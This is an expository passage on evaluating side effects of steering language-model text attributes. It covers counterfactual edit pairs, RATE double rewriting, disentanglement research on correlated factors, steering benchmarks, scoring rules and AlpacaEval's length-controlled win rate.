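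Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ on only one aspect. The last column shows the average rise in overall rating when that aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Edit pairs | Rise in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 3,505 | 1.84 stars |
| Service | 2,646 | 0.98 stars |
| Ambiance | 2,004 | 0.93 stars |
| Noise | 1,613 | 0.72 stars |

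A review edited to describe better food should also get a higher overall rating, and the rise when people make the edit is a useful reference for how large this side effect should be. If a model is asked to improve the food and the rating rises by 1.8 stars on average, its excess side effect on the rating is about zero. If it is asked to improve only the noise level and the rating rises by the same amount, it has probably made the rest of the review more positive too. Ratings of single reviews vary too much for this comparison. In the 176 cases where two workers edited the same review towards the same goal, the ratings of their versions often differed, though usually by no more than a star.

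Spillover into the other three aspects is harder to judge. The workers reached the requested label in 99% of their edits, but that figure covers only the aspect they had to change. The rate of spillover can't be measured from the edit pairs either, because a text whose other labels also changed isn't paired with its original. An evaluator would have to compare every edited text with its original on the three aspects the worker should have left alone. The full labels are public, so this would take little work.

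Two reviews in a pair can differ in more than the target attribute even when their other labels match. A random sample printed with the dataset includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as a pair for ambiance. The first is labeled negative on ambiance and the second as not mentioning it, but the edit actually changed the whole verdict, from one star to five. In another pair, a worker made a restaurant noisy by replacing "HOTEL restaurant" with "extremely loud restaurant". This also removed the fact that the restaurant is in a hotel, which none of the four labels covers. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) sensibly calls the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals".

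Many edits were also large. Abraham and colleagues measured the number of changed characters as a share of the longer text's length, and found that the distribution had peaks at 0.28 and 0.77. A review that is mostly about food loses most of its text when every mention of food has to be removed.

### Rewriting a text twice

Language models can write counterfactual pairs far more cheaply than people, but they tend to change more than the intended attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a way to cancel some of these changes. Its aim is to measure how an attribute affects a reward model, a program that scores answers during the training of a language model. A simple approach is to have a language model rewrite each text with the attribute reversed and compare the two scores. If the rewrite also fixes spelling mistakes,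 however, the difference in scores includes the effect of better spelling as well as that of the attribute.

RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y in which the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The effect δ for one text is:

- if the original lacks the attribute: δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
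- if the original has it: δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The estimate is the average of δ over all the texts. The original's own score never enters the calculation, so both sides of the comparison have the rewriter's habits in them. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions:

1. The unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that fixes typos when adding the attribute is equally likely to fix them when removing it.
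2. The score is a sum of two parts, one for the attribute and everything the rewriter never alters, and one for the unintended changes.

The first assumption implies that the unintended changes have the same average effect on both rewrites, and the second implies that subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. Reber and colleagues say these conditions are merely sufficient, and that the theorem is meant to show that the approach can work.

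To test it, they needed an attribute with a known effect, so they picked one that a reward model should ignore: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start the other way. These are the scores for one review with typos in 30% of its words:

| Comparison | Starts with a vowel | Starts with a consonant | Apparent effect of the vowel |
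|---|---|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | −7.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 |
| Rewrite of rewrite and rewrite | −5.6 | −5.6 | 0 |

GPT-4o had corrected the typos without being asked. The single rewrite therefore makes the vowel look harmful, while comparing the two clean texts from the double rewrite shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews both became more negative as the share of typos grew, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

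With this correction, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than the plain comparison did on several leading reward models, so part of what people call length bias may come from the data used to measure it. But typos are the ideal case for the method, because correcting them is unrelated to the first letter of a review, and the first rewrite leaves none for the second to correct.

### What double rewriting offers a steering test

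In a steering test, the evaluator can put a measured attribute such as word count in place of the reward. Suppose a model adds 30 words when asked to make a text formal and removes 10 when asked to make it informal. Let h be a habit that doesn't depend on the direction and f the part tied to formality:

h + f = 30 and h − f = −10, so h = 10 and f = 20

Whether double rewriting removes h from each text depends on what the model does in the second rewrite. If it added a polite closing sentence in the first, it may leave that sentence alone in the second. If it explains a little more in each rewrite, it will add another 10 words. The table shows both cases for two 200-word source texts.

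| Source | Habit | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Formal minus informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Once | 230 | 210 | 20 |
| Formal | Once | 190 | 210 | 20 |
| Informal | Every time | 230 | 220 | 10 |
| Formal | Every time | 190 | 220 | 30 |

If the habit occurs only once, every text gives the correct answer of 20. If it builds up with each rewrite, informal sources give 10 and formal sources give 30, so the average is 20 only when there are equally many of each. With 80% informal sources, the average would be 14. A third rewrite would show which case applies, because the informal source would return to 230 words in the first case and grow to 250 in the second.

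Reber and colleagues cancel out the habit because it distorts their measurement, but a steering evaluator should report it. The source and the second rewrite are equally formal, so the difference in their length comes from the habit. In the example, that difference is 10 words if the habit occurs in only one rewrite and 20 if it occurs in both. A model that adds 10 words whether the user wants formal or informal text isn't adding them because of what "formal" means, so they can fairly count against the model unless the source was unfinished or full of errors.

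*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control for the same problem. For some attributes, it subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite, and it reserves a separate part of its method for changes that all rewrites share. A steering benchmark could do something similar by asking the model to rewrite the text without changing its style. In the example, that request would add 10 words, and subtracting them would leave +20 for formal and −20 for informal.

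Neither control explains the remaining 20 words. They depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates RATE's first assumption. In a study of reward models, RATE's estimate for formality would therefore include whatever reward the model gives for length. For steering, the 20 words could be forced, because formal English needs more words to say the same thing, or the model could have learned that formal texts are long. Both would produce +20 and −20, so symmetry doesn't help to separate them.

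Deciding this requires other evidence. "I can't come on Friday because I'm ill" has eight words. "I am unable to attend on Friday owing to illness" has ten, but "Illness prevents my attendance on Friday" is just as formal and has six. This example doesn't show that a whole letter can be made formal without getting longer, because an editor would have to keep every point and still sound natural. If an editor produced a formal letter of the original length that readers accepted, the 20-word difference would be due to the model.

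### Attributes with no clean pair

For some texts, the requested change has no clear meaning. In one of Reber and colleagues' datasets, an assistant asks whether a user wants to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. The question is neutral, so there is no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to check for such cases and keep only datasets where the attribute consistently makes sense. A steering benchmark should drop requests with no clear meaning too, because any output will look like a failure.

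In factual text, the sentiment may be part of the factual claim. Another of their samples says that potatoes, tomatoes, okra and some other foods are "popular choices". GPT-4o made this negative by calling them "unpopular choices", which is a different claim about the world. A writer could instead keep the claim and criticize popular taste, but that would add an opinion the source didn't contain. Both rewrites change something besides sentiment.

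Length is a similar case, because extra words must add some content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use RATE to study five features that reward models may overvalue, including length and jargon. Their example for length expands a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to 41 words. The long version adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, a claim about cortisol, the hedge "may experience", and phrases like "muscular fortification" that make it almost as good an example of jargon.

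Whether a pair is clean therefore depends on which attributes the evaluator tracks. If it tracks only length, reading grade and formality, a text and two copies of it pasted together count as a perfect pair for length, even though readers wouldn't want the repetition.

The right reference pair also depends on how the request is worded. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are instructions to change different attributes. Under the second, a longer answer is part of the target, so a pair of texts with equal lengths would be the wrong reference.

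### Using one model's rewrites to judge another

Model-written pairs are attractive because they are cheap. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $10,778 for their study, which also covered a second task. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

If GPT-4o writes the reference texts and always pads formal prose by 20 words, another model with the same tendency will match the reference and show no excess side effect. A model that writes formally without padding will differ from the reference and may even score worse than the one that pads. Language models learn from similar text, so they are likely to share such tendencies. Double rewriting does not solve this problem, because it leaves in padding that is tied to formality.

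Having a model judge its own rewrites is no safer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked seven models to alter a text so that their own answer to a question about it would change. With one kind of prompt, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the models gave the intended answer to their altered texts only 19% to 61% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences, which matters because GPT-4o both generated their responses and served as one of the judges. Three people compared each of 100 pairs per feature. The preferences of the reward models and language models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models conflicted with it in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon. The human comparisons are a good check on the models' preferences, but they don't establish that the pairs differed only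 in the intended feature, since participants chose the response they preferred and weren't asked what else had changed.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, allows a change in one concept to alter others. It uses a causal graph that specifies which concepts influence which others. The researchers change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values, with the same fictional author and template. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, to avoid chance differences between the texts. The benchmark contains 1,317 pairs of interviews with nurses about workplace violence, 932 pairs of posts describing symptoms and 998 pairs of personal statements by job applicants. The texts average 311 to 351 words, much longer than most restaurant reviews.

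In the graph for job applicants, gender influences education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change the applicant's qualifications, and the pair is still correct by the benchmark's definition. In a steering test, the same change would be a clear failure, because someone who asks for "he" instead of "she" wants the degree to stay the same. The graph describes how traits might occur together in a population, not which traits a writer can combine in a text. Toker and colleagues also don't intend their graphs to mirror the real world.

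Their results show that the ranking of methods depends on the choice of reference. On CEBaB, earlier research had found that pairs written by a language model predicted a classifier's behaviour better than pairs of similar texts picked from a collection. On the new benchmark the order reversed, with an average error of 0.55 for the model-written pairs and 0.34 for the best method of picking similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews, and that this helps only when human edits are the reference. The new reference has its own bias, because GPT-4o wrote all the texts and is also one of the five models that the benchmark examines. If GPT-4o writes longer statements for stronger applicants, the reference will include that difference in length.

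Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, avoid the need for a second model. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and sampling amounts to adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total:

next word = the word w with the largest score(w) + noise(w)

Ravfogel and colleagues take a finished text and infer noise that could have produced it. They then run the steered model with the same noise to see what that text would have been under steering. Unlike ordinary comparisons, this separates the effect of steering from the random variation of a new sample. They applied the method to GPT2-XL and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both now old, and found that common interventions also changed text they weren't meant to affect. For example, an intervention on gender changed unrelated completions.

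The method works well for measuring a side effect of steering on a particular text. It can't show that the side effect was avoidable, because the counterfactual text comes from the steered model. If that model pads every formal letter, its counterfactual letters will be padded too, even when an editor could have made them formal without adding length.

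## Lessons from disentanglement research with known factors

Every text pair so far has left some doubt about what else changed between the two versions. Pictures drawn by a computer program remove this doubt, because the program can draw a large red cube and then draw it again at half the size with the same colour, position and lighting. If a neural network that should only shrink the cube also turns it orange, the colour change is the network's error, since the cube can be made smaller and stay red.

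Research on disentanglement relies on pictures whose factors, such as an object's size and colour, are known. A network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called a representation. The representation is disentangled if each number tracks one factor. If increasing one number makes the object both bigger and redder, size and colour are entangled. Standard datasets such as Shapes3D (solid objects in a coloured room) and dSprites (flat shapes) contain every combination of their factors and list the true values for every picture. An experimenter can therefore make two factors correlate in the training pictures and still test the network on all combinations.

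### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone, without labels or built-in assumptions, are not enough to find the right factors. Suppose the pictures come from two or more factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that vary independently:

p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d)

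Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with both of these properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Changing any single factor changes every component of f(z). Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The same set of pictures could have come from z or from f(z). A representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other, and there is no way to tell from the pictures which is right.

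Two factors are enough to see why. Let size s and colour c be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and define:

a = (s + c) / √2 and b = (s − c) / √2

Then a and b are also independent and follow bell curves with the same mean and variance. One program could draw the collection using size and colour, and another using "large and red" and "large but not red". Both descriptions fit the pictures equally well, though people prefer the first.

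*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the impossibility result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data doesn't help. Unsupervised disentanglement may still work in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. The proof covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result for dependent ones.

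Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

The theorem is a problem for discovering attributes from unlabelled text, but not for benchmarks like Chang and colleagues', which name their attributes and measure each with a formula. The problem is that whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a model raises difficulty by 0.4 and leaves formality unchanged. If the axes are instead "difficult and formal" and "difficult but informal", the same edit changes both by 0.28. Word counts can't show which axes are right, so benchmark designers should choose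 them based on what users ask for.

### Training on correlated pictures

Taller people tend to have longer feet, though anyone can imagine a tall person with small ones. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested whether networks can learn to separate factors that are linked in this way. They picked two factors, which here both run from 0 to 1, and sampled training pictures with probability:

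p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

A small σ means a strong correlation. All the other factors varied evenly and independently.

The study covers 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 learned from single pictures without labels. They span six methods, each run with six settings and five random seeds on five pairs of factors, with two to four correlation strengths per pair. The remaining 1,380 models learned from paired pictures.

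The table gives the results for object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D. The second column follows from the formula and compares how often opposite extremes occur, such as the smallest object at the largest angle, with how often matching values occur. The entanglement score is higher when two factors share numbers in the representation.

| σ | Frequency of opposite extremes | Entanglement of size and angle | Median of other pairs |
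|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0004% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 36% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The networks separated size from angle when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong. At σ = 0.2 or 0.4, one number typically grew with both size and angle, and another captured the small departures from that pattern, like a and b above. The effect was far smaller in other datasets. At the strongest correlation, the linked pair scored 0.17 in dSprites, compared with 0.13 for other pairs, and 0.20 compared with 0.16 in MPI3D, a set of robot-arm pictures.

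Träuble and colleagues also proved that correlated data can favour the wrong factors. The methods assume that the numbers in a representation are independent. Size and angle violate that assumption if they correlate at 0.8, but their rotated versions, a and b, satisfy it because they have zero correlation. Under this assumption, a disentangled model can't fit the data as well as an entangled one. Language models don't make the same assumption, so the proof doesn't show that they must entangle formality with difficulty. But it is a good reason not to treat a close fit to human text as evidence that the two can be controlled separately.

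One entangled network, trained at σ = 0.2, still accurately redrew large objects at small angles, a combination it had never seen in training. A language model may likewise be able to write a formal, easy-to-read notice even if its usual way of adding formality also makes the text harder to read.

### Why the standard scores showed nothing

The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation got stronger. Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging. Shapes3D has six factors, so it has 15 pairs. If one pair scores 0.38 for entanglement and the other 14 score 0.09, the average is 0.11, barely above the 0.09 it would be if no pair stood out. A steering benchmark with four attributes has six pairs, and averaging over them could similarly hide a strong link between difficulty and formality.

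Averaging only partly explained why the scores missed the entanglement. When Träuble and colleagues calculated the scores for the two correlated factors alone, only the DCI score clearly tracked it. A representation that mixed the true factors linearly would get a perfect BetaVAE score, even though such mixing is the fault the score should detect.

A model's average error also depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose its error is 0.2 on requests that follow the usual correlation and 0.5 on requests that go against it. If 90% of the requests follow the correlation, the average error is 0.23. If half do, it is 0.35. A text benchmark should therefore balance its requests across combinations, as Chang and colleagues partly do by sampling goals evenly, and report results for each pair and direction separately. Every combination in a balanced image test is feasible, but with text the evaluator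 has to check feasibility first, or the balanced test will include more impossible requests than the skewed one.

### How much supervision repaired

A few labels removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues found the two numbers in the trained networks that mixed size and angle, then used linear regression to predict the true size and angle from them. With 100 labelled pictures, entanglement fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. Using 10,000 labels lowered the 0.17 only to 0.15, still about twice the level of other pairs.

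The repair works less well for factors with no natural order, such as colour. For those, a small neural network with 1,000 labels lowered the entanglement between colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but between colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. Träuble and colleagues sampled the labelled pictures evenly from all combinations of factors, which is easy with a drawing program but hard with a corpus.

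Training on pairs of pictures worked better. The two pictures in a pair differed in one factor, and the network wasn't told which. Models trained this way often got a perfect DCI score regardless of the correlation, even though the pairs preserved it. When size changed, for example, the new size still had to follow the correlation with angle, so the change was usually small. These small changes to a single factor were enough to separate the factors. This is encouraging for text, since an editor can often make a sentence slightly more formal without changing anything else, but edited sentences are rarely as exact as the picture pairs were.

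### Scoring intended and unintended change separately

Full control over an attribute requires both consistency and restrictiveness, as defined in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019). In a program with separate dials for size, shape and colour, the size dial is consistent if the object's size never changes while that dial stays put, whatever happens to the other dials. It is restrictive if turning it changes only the object's size.

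A control can have either property without the other. Suppose a writing tool has a formality dial F and a difficulty dial D:

| Formality of the text | Difficulty of the text | Is F consistent? | Is F restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | D + F | Yes | No |
| F + D | D | No | Yes |
| F | D | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, a user who sets F always gets the requested formality, but raising F also makes the text harder. In the middle row, raising F changes only formality, but later raising D also makes the text more formal.

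Steering tests often measure either consistency or restrictiveness, but not both. Labroo and colleagues tested something close to consistency when they varied the requested level of a second concept and checked whether the first still came out in order. Chang and colleagues' requests to change a single attribute test restrictiveness. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the results don't contradict each other.

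Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, although their theory doesn't require it. They think this correlation has misled researchers into treating evidence of consistency as evidence of full disentanglement. Training on pairs that share one factor guarantees only that the factor's control is consistent, while training on pairs that differ in one factor guarantees only that it is restricted.

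Their definitions also work for correlated factors, because they vary one factor only within its usual range given the values of the others. This is mathematically convenient but makes for a lenient test of steering. If formal texts are nearly always hard to read, such a test would rarely include a request for a formal text that is easy to read.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that compares ways of removing a concept from a network's representation of an image. It shows how far the intended and unintended effects of steering can diverge. It uses images rather than text because an image model gives one representation per picture, while a language model spreads meaning over many tokens, and because tests of text usually rely on another language model as judge.

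Each method finds a vector v for a concept, such as smiling, and subtracts the part of the representation h that lies along it:

h̄ = h − (v · h) v

Collateral damage is the accuracy a classifier loses on images that never contained the concept. Some tasks also have exact pairs, such as a photo with and without a watermark. Steering disparity is the share of the watermark's damage to accuracy that remains after steering, where 0 means full repair and 1 means none.

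| Method | Detecting the concept in faces (0.5 is chance) | Accuracy lost on faces without it | Watermark damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.02 points | 39% |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.62 points | 11% |
| DiffMean | 0.83 | 15.3 points | 11% |
| LAT | 0.56 | 2.77 points | 4% |

(The face and watermark results come from different image models, and the watermark figures are for one pair of classes, huskies and cats.)

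A single score combining detection, repair and collateral damage would hide differences between methods. AurA and DiffMean detect concepts equally well and repair the watermark equally well, but DiffMean does about 25 times as much collateral damage to faces. LAT barely detects concepts in faces but repairs the watermark best.

The linear SVM's tiny loss on the faces doesn't prove that DiffMean's damage was avoidable. The faces have no exact pairs, so the table doesn't show how thoroughly either method removed the concept, and a method that did nothing would cause no collateral damage. On the watermark task, where exact pairs show the intended change, the SVM left more than three times as much damage as DiffMean.

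### Rare combinations and missing ones

Early disentanglement methods assumed that factors are independent, which real data seldom satisfies. Photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replaced this with a weaker assumption, that every combination of values is possible even if some are rare. A cow on sand is unusual, but it can happen. In symbols, with S for the set of values that occur:

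S(z₁, …, z_d) = S(z₁) × … × S(z_d)

Independent factors always satisfy this, but so can strongly correlated ones.

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, reached the same condition through causal reasoning. They call factors disentangled if none affects another, even if an outside cause makes them correlate. They proved that all combinations of such factors must occur if the outside cause never completely rules out any value. In their example of a violation, if the animal is a rabbit, the background can't be the sea, because rabbits can't swim.

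A corpus may therefore lack texts that are both formal and easy because formality really limits how easy a text can be, or because of something outside the text, such as who writes council notices. The theorem gives no way to tell which explanation is right. Even the rabbit example shows only what photographers come across, since image-editing software can produce a picture of a rabbit on the sea.

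Both papers measure gaps with the Hausdorff distance. They list every combination of the observed values, find the nearest real example to each, and report the largest of these distances. Suppose three texts have (formality, difficulty) values of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The formal, easy combination (1, 0) is missing, and the nearest text is at a distance of 1. If someone writes a text at (0.8, 0.1), the largest distance falls to 0.22. Adding a thousand more hard, formal texts would raise the correlation but leave this distance unchanged. An evaluator could calculate it over acceptable rewrites of a single source to find where to look for a missing rewrite, though not whether one exists.

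Roth and colleagues added a penalty for such gaps to existing methods and trained more than 20,000 models. These are median DCI scores out of 100 on Shapes3D for one common method, β-VAE, tested on uncorrelated pictures:

| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor linked to all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

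The penalty helped in every row, but strong correlations still did a lot of harm. Pushing the β-VAE harder towards independence also reduced the gaps, but it made disentanglement worse because the factors in the training data weren't independent.

A text benchmark that rewards low correlation between attributes would have the same flaw. A model may write mostly hard, formal text by default and still have good control, as long as it writes easy, formal text on request. The benchmark should test whether the model can produce each feasible combination when asked, regardless of how often that combination appears by default.

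Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Four attributes with ten levels each have 10,000 combinations, but only 600 if the evaluator takes two attributes at a time. Roth and colleagues therefore check only pairs, which can miss a link among three attributes, such as word count, sentence count and average sentence length.

### Checking a score where the answer is known

A grammar can generate sentences with known attributes, which is the closest text comes to Shapes3D. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 382,459 generated training sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers could make any two values correlate, for example by including more science sentences with positive sentiment. They looked for each concept in the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

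The concepts looked well separated by the standard scores. Most of the internal features that Mueller and colleagues extracted responded to only one concept, though each concept was typically spread over about ten features. Simple classifiers identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation in their training data passed 0.5. But when they steered the feature that best matched a concept, other concepts often changed too. A feature that responds only to tense can still affect other concepts when it is turned up. English allows either tense in either voice, so if steering tense also changes voice, that is a fault the standard scores missed.

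Evaluators can check a steering score even more cheaply by simulating a model with a known fault, without generating any text. Suppose a simulated model makes every requested change in full but also adds half of any change in difficulty to formality. A good measure of the fault should give the same answer whatever the request. Orthogonality doesn't:

| Requested (difficulty, formality) | Delivered | Orthogonality |
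|---|---|---|
| +0.4, 0 | +0.4, +0.2 | 0.45 |
| +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4, +0.6 | 0.20 |
| +0.4, −0.4 | +0.4, −0.2 | 0.32 |

The unrequested rise in formality is 0.2 in every row. Subtracting the requested formality from the delivered formality gives exactly this figure, but orthogonality more than halves when the user also wants a more formal text. A benchmark's designers could run dozens of such simulations in an afternoon, with noise added and some combinations missing, before paying for any model output.

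### Text has no renderer

The most important difference for steering between Shapes3D pictures and text is that size and colour are inputs to the drawing program, so every combination is feasible by construction, whereas formality and difficulty are measured from a finished text. No known program accepts a consent form's content, a level of formality and a level of difficulty and returns an acceptable text for every combination. If one existed, evaluators could look up which requests are feasible.

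Synthetic text avoids the problem only by being very simple. *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (2021) uses sentences that state a person's name, occupation, city and year. Any city can go with any occupation, but all four factors are facts, so changing one changes the content. The paper notes that a factor may be absent from a sentence, whereas every object in a picture has some size. *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2021) extracts five factors, including tense, negation and gender, from real restaurant and shop reviews. These factors are easy to detect, but they aren't what a user wants to change when asking for a friendlier letter.

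Even a grammatical change can affect another attribute. "The nurse checked the pump" has five words. The passive version, "The pump was checked by the nurse", has seven, because it needs "was" and "by". Leaving out the nurse cuts it to four words but omits who did the checking. An evaluator who holds content fixed therefore has to accept two extra words in the passive, whereas a drawing program could change an object's colour without altering its size.

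For longer texts, Toker and colleagues use a language model as the renderer, which writes both versions of each pair. They call the pairs "silver" because the process and the texts are both synthetic, although the pairs are exact by the rules of that process. Unlike a drawing program, which keeps an object's colour the same when its size changes, a language model may reword every sentence when one concept changes. Its pairs therefore show what that particular model does with the new settings, and a better writer might change less.

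People could build a small part of the missing renderer by hand. A hospital appointment notice, for example, contains only the date, the time, the place and what to bring. Skilled writers could try to produce it at three levels of formality, three of difficulty and two of length, making 18 versions. Other readers would check that each version keeps all the facts and sounds natural. Each version that passes shows that its combination of attributes is feasible for that notice. The method would be expensive for a long consent form, but a few dozen short notices would give text benchmarks their first sources for which the evaluator knows in advance which requests a writer can meet.

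## Scoring rules that allow for expected side effects

A benchmark needs a rule for turning a side effect into a score, even when the feasible versions of each notice are known. Suppose a user asks only for a passage that is harder to read. The model raises difficulty by 0.40, as requested, but also raises formality by 0.20. Skilled writers who raise the difficulty of the same passage by 0.40 raise its formality by 0.08 on average. In the best acceptable rewrite anyone has found, formality rises by only 0.02.

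Let s be the model's change in formality, h the writers' average, b the change in the best known rewrite, and d the change in difficulty. In the last row, β is the rise in formality that a regression predicts per unit of difficulty.

| Rule | Formula | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Charge every side effect | s | 0.20 |
| Subtract a human reference | s − h | 0.12 |
| Compare with the best known rewrite | s − b | 0.18 |
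| Adjust by regression | s − βd | Depends on β |

Every row scores the same output, so choosing a reference means choosing the standard for judging it. A penalty of 0.20 is right for a user who wanted formality left unchanged. The user would gain 0.12, on average, by hiring a skilled writer instead. The 0.18 figure is the most useful for judging whether the model could have done better, because an actual text shows that at least that much was avoidable.

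A counterfactual text pair can replace the writers' average if it makes the same change in the same direction. Reber and colleagues estimate effects separately for texts that start with an attribute and texts that start without it, and warn that the two can differ substantially. A reference for making text harder should therefore come from people who made text harder.

Subtraction can also give a model credit for changing an attribute less than the reference does. If the model had not changed formality, its excess over the writers would be −0.08. That credit is fair here because the user didn't ask for more formality, but it would be unfair if the reference change were necessary. When writers lengthen a consent form to explain platelets, a model that adds no words has probably left out the explanation. In such cases, the penalty should be the absolute difference between the model's change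 and the reference change.

Evaluators should keep negative excess values when they average. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the writers, and its measured excess varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. Replacing every negative value with zero would give the model an average excess of about 0.04 from noise alone.

### What regression adjustment removes

The charge under regression depends on which texts the evaluator uses to estimate β. These hypothetical values all describe the same output:

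| Texts used to estimate β | β | Predicted rise in formality | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled writers' rewrites | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Existing texts, from novels to news | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| The model's own rewrites | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

Regression fitted to writers' rewrites gives the same answer as subtracting the human average. It can also estimate the side effect expected from changes of a size that no writer attempted, provided the relationship is close to a straight line. Fitted to existing texts, regression removes the penalty for nearly every side effect common in human prose. Fitted to the model's own rewrites, it removes the penalty completely, because the side effect is perfectly predictable if the model always adds formality to hard text.

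The best-known use of regression adjustment in evaluating language models had a different purpose, which was to correct for an automatic judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, gives the same 805 instructions to a model and a baseline, and GPT-4 Turbo judges which answer is better. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

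To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted the following equation, simplified here by measuring each model relative to the baseline:

P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ / σ) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general strength, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model. Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already far longer than the baseline's gains little from extra words.

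The adjusted win rate comes from setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

For example, if ψ × γ is zero for an instruction, θ = 0.2, φ = 0.5, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.76), or 64%. If the two answers are equally long, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

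The adjustment narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that increase was 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Copying this method directly would be a mistake in a steering test. AlpacaEval's designers set the length difference to zero to estimate which model would win if length played no part. When the request is to make a text harder, setting the change in difficulty to zero would estimate the formality of a rewrite that never attempted the request. The score would then leave out the side effect of making the text harder, as the residuals in Chang and colleagues' regression mostly did.

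### Later use and criticism

Length control can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the model's losses to its short answers and predicted that it would do well at equal length. This adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a less artificial test, in which changing the length a model was told to aim for moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

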